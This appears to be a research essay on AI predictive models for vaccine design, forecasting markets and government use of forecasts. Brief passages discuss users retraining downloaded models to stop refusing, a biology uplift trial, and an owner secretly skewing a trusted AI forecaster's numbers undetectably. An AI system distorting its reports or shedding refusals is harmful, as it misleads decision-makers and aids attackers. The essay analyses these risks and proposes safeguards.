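Laboratories can rarely test every candidate for a vaccine, drug or material. A predictive model can rank the candidates so that researchers test the most promising ones first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates would work, and a laboratory can test 100 a week. Testing at random would find about one working candidate a week. If five of the model's top 100 work, the laboratory finds in one week what would otherwise take about five weeks, even though the other 95 fail.

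Researchers can also retrain the model on each round of experimental results. *Predicting high-fitness viral protein variants with Bayesian active learning and biophysics* describes VIRAL, a system that does this for variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. It estimates how well each variant would spread and how uncertain that estimate is, which helps researchers choose the next experiments. VIRAL found up to five times as many high-risk variants as random sampling, while testing less than 1% of the possible ones. According to Harvard Gazette's *Forecasting the next variant* (2025), these gains come from simulations, so VIRAL has not yet been shown to work in a real outbreak.

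Running fewer experiments may not save much time overall. If choosing a vaccine takes five weeks, and making, testing and approving it takes another 45, cutting the first step to one week shortens the whole process by only 8%.

AI forecasters can rank whole projects in a similar way. After some philanthropists began a project to end respiratory infections, Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the American rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system estimated 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement among these forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three may have relied on the same facts and nobody can check the answer until 2040. A funder would also need to know how much its own money would raise the chance of success.

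### Predicting which variants will escape immunity

A vaccine prompts the body to make antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. As more people become immune, variants that their antibodies no longer attach to gain an advantage. If vaccine makers could predict those variants, they could test vaccines against them before the variants spread.

*Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) presented EVEscape, an early model for this purpose. For each mutation, it combines the chances that the virus would still function, that antibodies could reach the mutated part, and that the mutation would stop them from attaching. The model learns the first from the evolution of related viruses and estimates the other two from the viral protein's structure and chemistry. EVEscape can make predictions before an outbreak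 because, unlike laboratory tests of escape, it doesn't need antibodies from people who have already been infected or vaccinated.

The researchers trained EVEscape on sequences from before January 2020, then compared its predictions with what happened in the pandemic, focusing on the part of the virus that scientists had studied most. By May 2023, half of the model's top predictions had appeared, up from 3% in December 2020. The figure was 46% for laboratory experiments from 17 months into the pandemic and 32% for experiments from seven months earlier. EVEscape also ranked each of four major variants first among the hundreds or thousands of new strains that appeared in the same fortnight.

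These results are impressive, but the researchers designed the model after the pandemic had shown which kinds of mutation mattered, and this knowledge may have influenced their choices. The slow rise from 3% to 50% also means a correct prediction can take years to come true. A vaccine maker needs to know what will spread next winter, but Thadani and colleagues acknowledge that EVEscape can't predict a virus's exact course.

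Several of the same researchers later used the method to create stand-ins for future variants. In *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, Youssef, Gurev and colleagues (2025) designed 83 versions of the coronavirus's outer protein and tested them on particles that can't reproduce. The designs resisted antibodies about as well as variants that emerged up to 12 months later.

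The team then used some of the designs to reassess a COVID-19 booster. They measured how far they could dilute boosted people's blood serum and still block half of infections, so a higher number means stronger protection. The average was 1,931 against variants from the four months before the booster campaign, which suggested that the booster worked well. The results ranged from 193 to 4,029 against the designs, and from 308 to 587 against three variants that emerged later. The designs could therefore have warned officials that protection might weaken, although the researchers made the comparison afterwards. They measured only antibodies, but other immune defences, such as T cells, are often essential for lasting protection.

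Models become less accurate as a virus evolves away from the strains in their training data. Sheffield, Bruneau and colleagues (2026), in *Combining machine learning and iterative experiments to keep pace*, tried to correct this with repeated small experiments. They tested three successive models on variants absent from all three models' training data. The correlation between predicted and measured antibody binding rose from 0.37 to 0.46 and then to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last model also selected four antibodies from a larger collection, and experiments confirmed that these bound the new variants better than the five antibodies in its latest training data. But the largest gain came after the team had measured many variants from the same families as those in the test, so researchers may need to repeat the experiments whenever the virus changes substantially.

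### Choosing next winter's flu vaccine

Influenza allows more frequent tests, because health officials have to predict its evolution twice a year. They choose vaccine strains about 8 to 12 months before people receive the vaccine, according to *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* (Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues, 2025). If a different strain spreads in the meantime, the vaccine protects less well. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025) cites official estimates that American flu vaccines were, on average, less than 40% effective against outpatient illness between 2012 and 2021.

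That paper presents VaxSeer, which MIT describes as having two parts, one that predicts how widely each strain will spread and another that predicts how well a vaccine will work against it. A vaccine that worked only against strains predicted to cause 70% of infections would have a predicted coverage of 70%. eWeek's *Flu Vaccine Accuracy Gets a Boost From MIT's New AI Model* reports that VaxSeer did better at predicting the dominant strains of H3N2, a major type of seasonal flu, in nine of ten past seasons. In 2016 it selected a strain that the World Health Organization (WHO) did not add to the vaccine until the following year.

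*VirPLM* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on 26 seasons from 2012 to 2024, retraining it for each season on earlier data only. In most of the seasons for which they compared vaccine choices, the researchers estimated that the model's preferred strain would have covered more of the circulating viruses than the WHO's choice. However, when laboratory measurements were missing, they used predictions from a version of the same model trained on later data, so the evaluation was partly based on the model's own predictions. A more convincing test would be to publish the model's choice before each season and measure the match in a laboratory afterwards.

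Better flu vaccines could save many lives but would hardly change the risk of human extinction. These methods might matter more in a severe pandemic if they helped scientists design a vaccine that kept working as the virus evolved. But the methods learn from the evolution of related viruses, and Youssef and colleagues note that scientists have sequenced too few samples of many high-risk viruses. An engineered pathogen might also differ from anything in the evolutionary record.

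### Getting the defence first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce existential risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that protection arrives before the danger. Forethought applies this idea to AI tools.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 24 months and the defence against it in 27. If a predictor cuts the development time of both by 20%, the technology arrives after 19.2 months and the defence after 21.6, so the period without protection shrinks from 3 months to 2.4. A predictor that accelerates all science equally therefore shortens this period slightly but doesn't remove it. If the predictor speeds up only the defence, the defence arrives 2.4 months before the dangerous technology.

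Developers can aim for the second result by building tools with mainly protective uses. For example, Forethought suggests contact-tracing apps that use detailed information about each person to give individual advice about exposure to a disease. Such apps would be of little use to an attacker. Models that predict the properties of viruses are harder to classify as mainly protective.

### The same knowledge can help an attacker

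The US Agency for International Development (USAID) faced this problem in its search for unknown viruses. From 2009, its PREDICT programme sampled wild animals in many countries. Supporters argued that finding dangerous viruses early would help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks. In 2021, USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, with a planned budget of $125 million. Critics, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, warned that identifying the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would tell potential attackers which ones to make. They also doubted that this knowledge would help vaccine makers much, since nobody can fully test a vaccine against a virus that isn't yet infecting people. USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023.

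The disagreement depends partly on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose such a list would prevent 20,000 expected deaths a year from natural outbreaks, and a deliberate release would kill 20 million people. The list would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a release by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Predictions of viral escape carry a similar risk because they can help both vaccine makers and people who want to defeat a vaccine. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts could in theory be misused, but think responsible development and sharing can keep the risk low. Scientists could, for instance, publish which vaccine performed best and share the detailed predictions only with vaccine makers.

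A pure predictor would be much more dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a government could ask it about a world where a global war had prevented AGI, then copy the weapons people had designed there. The government might justify this as a way to stop others from doing it first. Terrorists could ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented AGI, then try to build the virus. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted strong security for the models and some secrecy about their abilities, because other groups are more likely to develop a capability once they know it is possible.

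A company can make misuse harder by keeping a model on secure computers, admitting only approved users and monitoring what they ask. These measures fail once anyone can download the model, because users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests and the developer can't recall the copies. Checking users' qualifications isn't enough either, since experts may pose the greater threat. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on dangerous biological tasks when they had a language model's help, compared with 0.37 when they used only the internet. Graders found none of the plans fully workable.

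Screening orders for synthetic DNA can catch some of the people who get past those limits. It should stop many inexperienced attackers, but it works less well against unfamiliar sequences and when some suppliers don't screen. Predictive models might help by estimating whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

### Why brain emulation and tiny machines might not help

Hubinger and colleagues also considered using a predictor to develop whole brain emulation or nanoscale manufacturing. Brain emulation might speed up safety research by providing more or faster researchers. Nanoscale manufacturing might give a leading developer more money and computing power, which it could use to build a better predictor.

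They doubted that a better predictor would solve the problem, because they had no method for making arbitrarily capable predictors safe. Their approach relies on predicting what people could achieve without AI, so it can't safely use abilities beyond that level. More computing power could take a model past that level without making it any safer. Asking the model for such advanced technology would also increase simulation risk.

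### What AI forecasters have earned

The largest reported profit from an AI forecaster in 2026 went to one of the developers behind Preseen. According to the Hindustan Times, he turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. FutureSearch started with $100,000 on Kalshi and gained 6%, or $6,000, between June and early September. At that pace, it would earn about $26,000 in a year, less than the salary of one researcher.

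Astral Codex Ten also reports a founder's claim that his company's market-neutral portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. Such a portfolio balances bets on rising and falling prices so that its returns don't depend on the market as a whole. The post acknowledges that the result could be luck, and it gives no audited record.

Survivorship bias makes the Preseen result hard to interpret. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and developers whose systems lost their first $35 are unlikely to appear in the news. At fair prices, a trader with no skill has at most about a 1-in-55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If a million such traders took enough risk, about 18 could succeed. Skill probably played a part, because Preseen's system also beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. A better estimate of what AI forecasters earn would include every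 account that used one, with its losses and running costs.

### Would the profits last and reach safety work?

A trader profits by being more accurate than the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, its true chance is 60%, and the price is 50 cents. A trader who knows the true chance makes 10 cents per contract on average. Once rivals with similar systems push the price to 59 cents, the average profit falls to one cent, which may not cover fees. So AI forecasters could all become more accurate while their owners earn less.

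The Preseen developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems had begun competing with him. Multiplying his money by the same factor again would give him about $108 billion. The stock market is much larger, but its traders include wealthy firms that can build their own forecasters. New rivals can also enter cheaply, as Jeffrey Liang's win in the summer Metaculus Cup showed.

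The owner of a pure predictor might earn billions by investing early in the right inventions, which is the income Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. But they also expected other developers to copy the leader's approach, in which case the advantage might last only until another company had a similar predictor.

The profits known so far are too small to buy much influence over AI development. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. At that rate, they would spend $1.94 million in about a minute and a half. A $1.94 million safety fund couldn't outbid AI companies for many researchers, but it could pay for smaller projects. It would cover nearly three grants like the one that helped extend the VIEWS conflict forecasts.

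The profits would not necessarily go to safety work. Investors in forecasting start-ups expect a return, and the owners may prefer to spend any profits on more powerful AI. A promise to donate also depends on the business surviving. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a fund that supported work on existential risk, but the fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Founders who want the money to reach safety work could give a charity a binding claim to a share of the profits from the start.

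Trading can also conflict with giving early warning. Someone whose system detects signs of a pandemic could earn more by betting against airlines before telling anyone. The trades might lower airline share prices and alert other investors, but a health ministry would learn much more from the forecast itself. A company that wanted to fund safety work through trading would need a rule to disclose such warnings immediately, even when that cost it money.

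## Would decision-makers act on a good forecast?

Governments have often ignored good forecasts. American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for ten years, but their reports rarely cited it. In early 2020, ministers heard warnings about COVID-19 weeks before they took strong measures. AI forecasters are faster and cheaper than these earlier programmes, which removes some obstacles, but someone with authority must still be ready to act on the forecast.

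### A prediction market that few reports cited

In 2003, the American defence research agency DARPA set up a market for betting on geopolitical events. It ended the same year because of controversy over betting on national security, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). The next attempt, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, opened in 2010. It was classified, and staff used points instead of money to trade contracts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date.

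*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the US intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. Yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. From 2010 to 2015, the agencies' research body, IARPA, also funded a tournament in which teams competed to combine people's stated probabilities. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the classified market by 25% to 30%. None of the interviewees knew of a finished report that had used forecasts of this kind.

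The evidence that the market beat ordinary intelligence reports is weaker than it first appears. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and put the same questions to the market, which was more accurate. But the reports described likelihood in words, so other experienced analysts had to estimate the probability each phrase implied. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) also pointed out that the market's forecasters had chosen to take part, received clear feedback and could update their answers, which analysts often can't do when a policymaker needs a report urgently. The market may have done better because it attracted better forecasters, although policymakers could have benefited from it either way.

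No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't part of their research mission, and the funding expired in 2020.

### Why intelligence analysts ignored it

Resnick Samotin and her co-authors asked 25 people who had produced or used intelligence how new forecasting projects could become permanent, then sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. The obstacles included bureaucratic politics (60% of interviews), decision-makers' lack of interest (56%), and ignorance of how well the forecasts worked (48%). Difficulty of use and lack of transparency each came up in only 8%.

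Analysts had little to gain from citing the market and something to lose. The market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's, and a record of numerical forecasts would show who had been wrong. One interviewee had assumed that the market's users were bored and had no real job.

Another interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Whether that is true depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a response would cost $100 million and prevent $400 million of damage if a crisis came, which makes it worthwhile when the chance of a crisis is above 25%. An official who guesses 30% would pay for it. A better forecast, equally likely to be 20% or 40%, would prevent a wasteful response half the time and be worth $10 million on average. If the response cost only $40 million, the forecast would be worth nothing,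 because the response would be worthwhile at either figure.

Most of the officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted percentages instead of words. American intelligence standards let analysts call an event "likely" if its chance is from 55% to 80%, a range that could easily include the point at which a response becomes worthwhile. In survey experiments that Jeffrey Friedman and two colleagues published in 2017, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But the decisions were hypothetical, without the pressures of a real crisis.

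The 25 interviews record opinions about why the market failed, all from people who knew something about it. Few analysts used it regularly, so most may not have used it enough to be bothered by a confusing design or an unexplained number. Still, many interviewees agreed that it would help if a senior official asked for the forecasts. One suggested putting some of them in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want their work to have the same influence.

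### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND platform

Britain started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan or how far COVID-19 rates would fall. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts.

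Ciocca and colleagues suggested Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people across government took part. Their participation shows that officials will forecast in their spare moments, but not whether any minister used a forecast. There was still some demand in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software to help with "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment".

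The closest American equivalent, INFER, has closed and is now a read-only archive. It opened in 2022 at the University of Maryland as a public forecasting platform for US policymakers, and moved to the research organisation RAND in 2024. In its review of that year, RAND (2024) described forecasts on Russian disinformation in Germany, China's ability to make advanced chips, and unlikely but severe security crises. RAND's researchers and at least one government client used them, but the review didn't identify a decision that changed as a result. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the platform the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy.

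According to RAND's archive, forecasters wrote 183,752 explanations for their forecasts on 409 questions. That is about 450 per question, far more than any official would read. People in the field had expected more from such projects. In 2022, Ciocca and colleagues' interviewees put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74% on average. They could still be right, although the question didn't define adoption.

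### The warnings of early 2020

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, but Britain's first lockdown did not begin until 23 March. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, almost half the total.

Some warnings didn't reach the person who could act on them. On 29 January, the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote a memo warning that the virus might kill half a million Americans, but President Trump later said he hadn't seen it. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this can happen in any central government. Officials first monitor an issue, then decide whether to write to senior leaders about it, before a decision-maker gives any direction, and a warning can stop at any of these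 steps.

Other people saw the danger but underestimated it, and better forecasts could have helped a great deal. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 recorded cases a month later, and it did. Britain's scientific advisers at first thought infections were doubling every five or six days, when the true figure was closer to three. Infections that double every six days slightly more than double in a week, while infections that double every three days grow fivefold.

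Even ministers who believed the warnings had no agreed response. Britain's main pandemic plan dealt with influenza and didn't consider a national lockdown, so it didn't specify what level of infection should trigger one. The strongest measures were also extremely disruptive. In January, a 10% chance of a severe pandemic would have been a poor reason to close every school, but a very good reason to buy protective equipment and expand laboratories.

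Not having a plan for moderate probabilities was therefore probably more damaging than not having a better forecast, though this is easier to see in hindsight. In 2009, governments bought large stocks of vaccine for an influenza pandemic that turned out to be mild, and critics accused them of overreacting. Officials who remembered this had some reason to hesitate in 2020.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

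If governments had stopped COVID-19 in February 2020, many people would have concluded that it had never been a serious threat. Preventing a disaster can therefore damage trust in a forecaster who correctly warned of it.

Suppose a minister thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. Without a response, a disaster would follow half of a good forecaster's warnings and a tenth of a bad one's. The government responds to every warning and prevents 80% of the disasters. After three warnings and no disaster, a minister who didn't account for the responses would think there was a 15% chance that the forecaster was good, but the correct figure is 44%. The minister might therefore ignore the fourth warning because the government had handled the first three well.

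Voters can weaken politicians' incentive to prepare for disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

Forecasters can protect themselves to some extent by publishing two probabilities in advance, one assuming the government responds and one assuming it doesn't. If the government does respond, nobody can check the second probability, but researchers can look at similar places that did nothing. In 2020, for example, they could compare cities that closed early in the Covid pandemic with cities that waited. Researchers couldn't make such a comparison for an existential catastrophe if it affected everyone at once.

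### What AI forecasters change

AI forecasters spare decision-makers the long wait for a small group of experts to answer their questions. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. An official could ask a question on the morning of a meeting, then ask how the answer would change if an ally withdrew or a ceasefire failed.

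De Neufville argues that using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. An official can't learn from a probability alone why something is likely or what would make it less so. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes a similar complaint about human forecasts. Its example is 50 superforecasters who studied the origins of COVID-19. Good Judgment reported that they had used base rates and scientific evidence, but didn't specify them.

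AI forecasters can write out their reasons for every forecast. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources for its forecast about the common cold. An official can read the explanation to check whether the system missed an important fact, although a fluent explanation may not show how the model arrived at its number.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why people might trust AI forecasters more than human ones. Many people already expect a machine to produce exact numbers, so an 11% chance may sound less arrogant coming from an AI. A well-known product is also easier to explain to a committee than a group of anonymous superforecasters. But governments already adopt policies that almost no expert supports, and many people repeat claims that the AI on their phone would immediately correct.

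The blog's author then gave an example of the problem himself. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with checks on data centre activity. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for a higher number because his movement was putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably unreliable on this question. He may well have been right, since nobody has tested them on questions like this, but an official with a favourite policy could make the same objection to almost any unwelcome forecast.

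Some governments have begun to use these systems. Hürriyet Daily News reported in 2026 that the start-up Mantic had worked for the British government, but gave no details. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, told the paper that hedge funds were the quickest buyers because they could move fast when they saw a chance to make money. A fund manager can act on a forecast within minutes and see the profit or loss soon afterwards, while a health minister may need permission from several departments and may never find out whether the decision was right.

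*AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), a study by CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly and that they were more willing to trust intelligence produced with AI when sources that didn't use AI supported it. This caution is sensible, but independent support will be harder to find as more analysts use AI in their own research.

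### If officials rely on AI too much

Officials might also defer to an AI forecaster when they should question it. Suppose the AI misses 10% of serious threats and an experienced analyst, working separately, misses 20%. If either can raise the alarm and their errors are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the analyst starts accepting every AI forecast, they miss 10%, five times as many.

The same thing could happen between countries. If ten governments used separate forecasters and one government's forecaster spotted a new pathogen, that government could warn the other nine. If all ten used the same model, they would probably all miss it. Using models from different companies may not prevent this. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate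 models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Whoever controls a trusted forecaster could use it to influence decisions without visibly harming its record. Suppose a government will act if the chance of a crisis is above 25%, and the honest forecast is 27%. The owner could prevent the response by reporting 22%. If the owner did this on one question in 100, the average Brier score would get worse by about 0.000025, far too little for anyone to notice.

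Officials could manipulate the result too. When a forecast took weeks and cost thousands of dollars, few people could afford to ask twice. An official can now try 20 versions of a question and show a minister only the most convenient answer. A simple safeguard would be to log every question and have someone outside the department inspect the log.

### Which remedies have governments tried?

Forecasters have long asked for published track records. Barbara Mellers, who led the Good Judgment Project with Philip Tetlock, argued in a National Academies publication that intelligence agencies couldn't judge new tools or training without a numerical measure of accuracy. RAND's forecasting platform published its track record but closed anyway. Its archive still shows how 298 questions turned out and who forecast them best. A public record would also give little protection against a model's owner who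 altered only a few important forecasts, so governments may need to run their own copies of the model.

Another remedy is to require analysts to mention the forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of Resnick Samotin and colleagues' interviewees supported such a rule. It would prevent analysts from ignoring an inconvenient forecast without forcing them to accept it. Opponents thought analysts would treat it as a formality, and one warned that it could create lasting resistance.

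RAND researchers have tried to fit forecasts into work that officials already do. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasts to established methods such as scenario planning. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) gives a procedure for this. A team writes several scenarios, identifies early signs of each, and turns the most useful signs into forecasting questions. It then updates the scenarios as the answers come in and briefs policymakers in time for their regular planning decisions. This would address the complaint that forecasts aren't tied to any decision, but the paper describes the method as exploratory.

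Governments have done little to compare independent forecasting systems. In one trial, INFER and Cosmic Bazaar asked their separate crowds the same questions and looked for disagreements. Governments could do this much more cheaply with AI forecasters, but they would first need to check how often those forecasters make the same mistakes.

The best-supported way to get decision-makers to act on a forecast is to agree on the response in advance. In July 2020, a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered the release of United Nations money under rules aid agencies had already settled. The World Food Programme sent each family about $53 before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who hadn't received the money.

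Floods are common enough for agencies to set such rules from past data, but engineered pandemics are not. A government could still agree on cheap first steps. For example, it could fund extra testing whenever two independent forecasters each gave a new outbreak at least a 1% chance of killing a million people, and leave decisions about borders and schools to ministers. If each round of testing cost $5 million and forecasts met the threshold four times a year, the government would spend $20 million a year, almost all of it on outbreaks that never became major pandemics. Ministers would have to defend that spending from the start, because it could look like waste after a few years without a pandemic.
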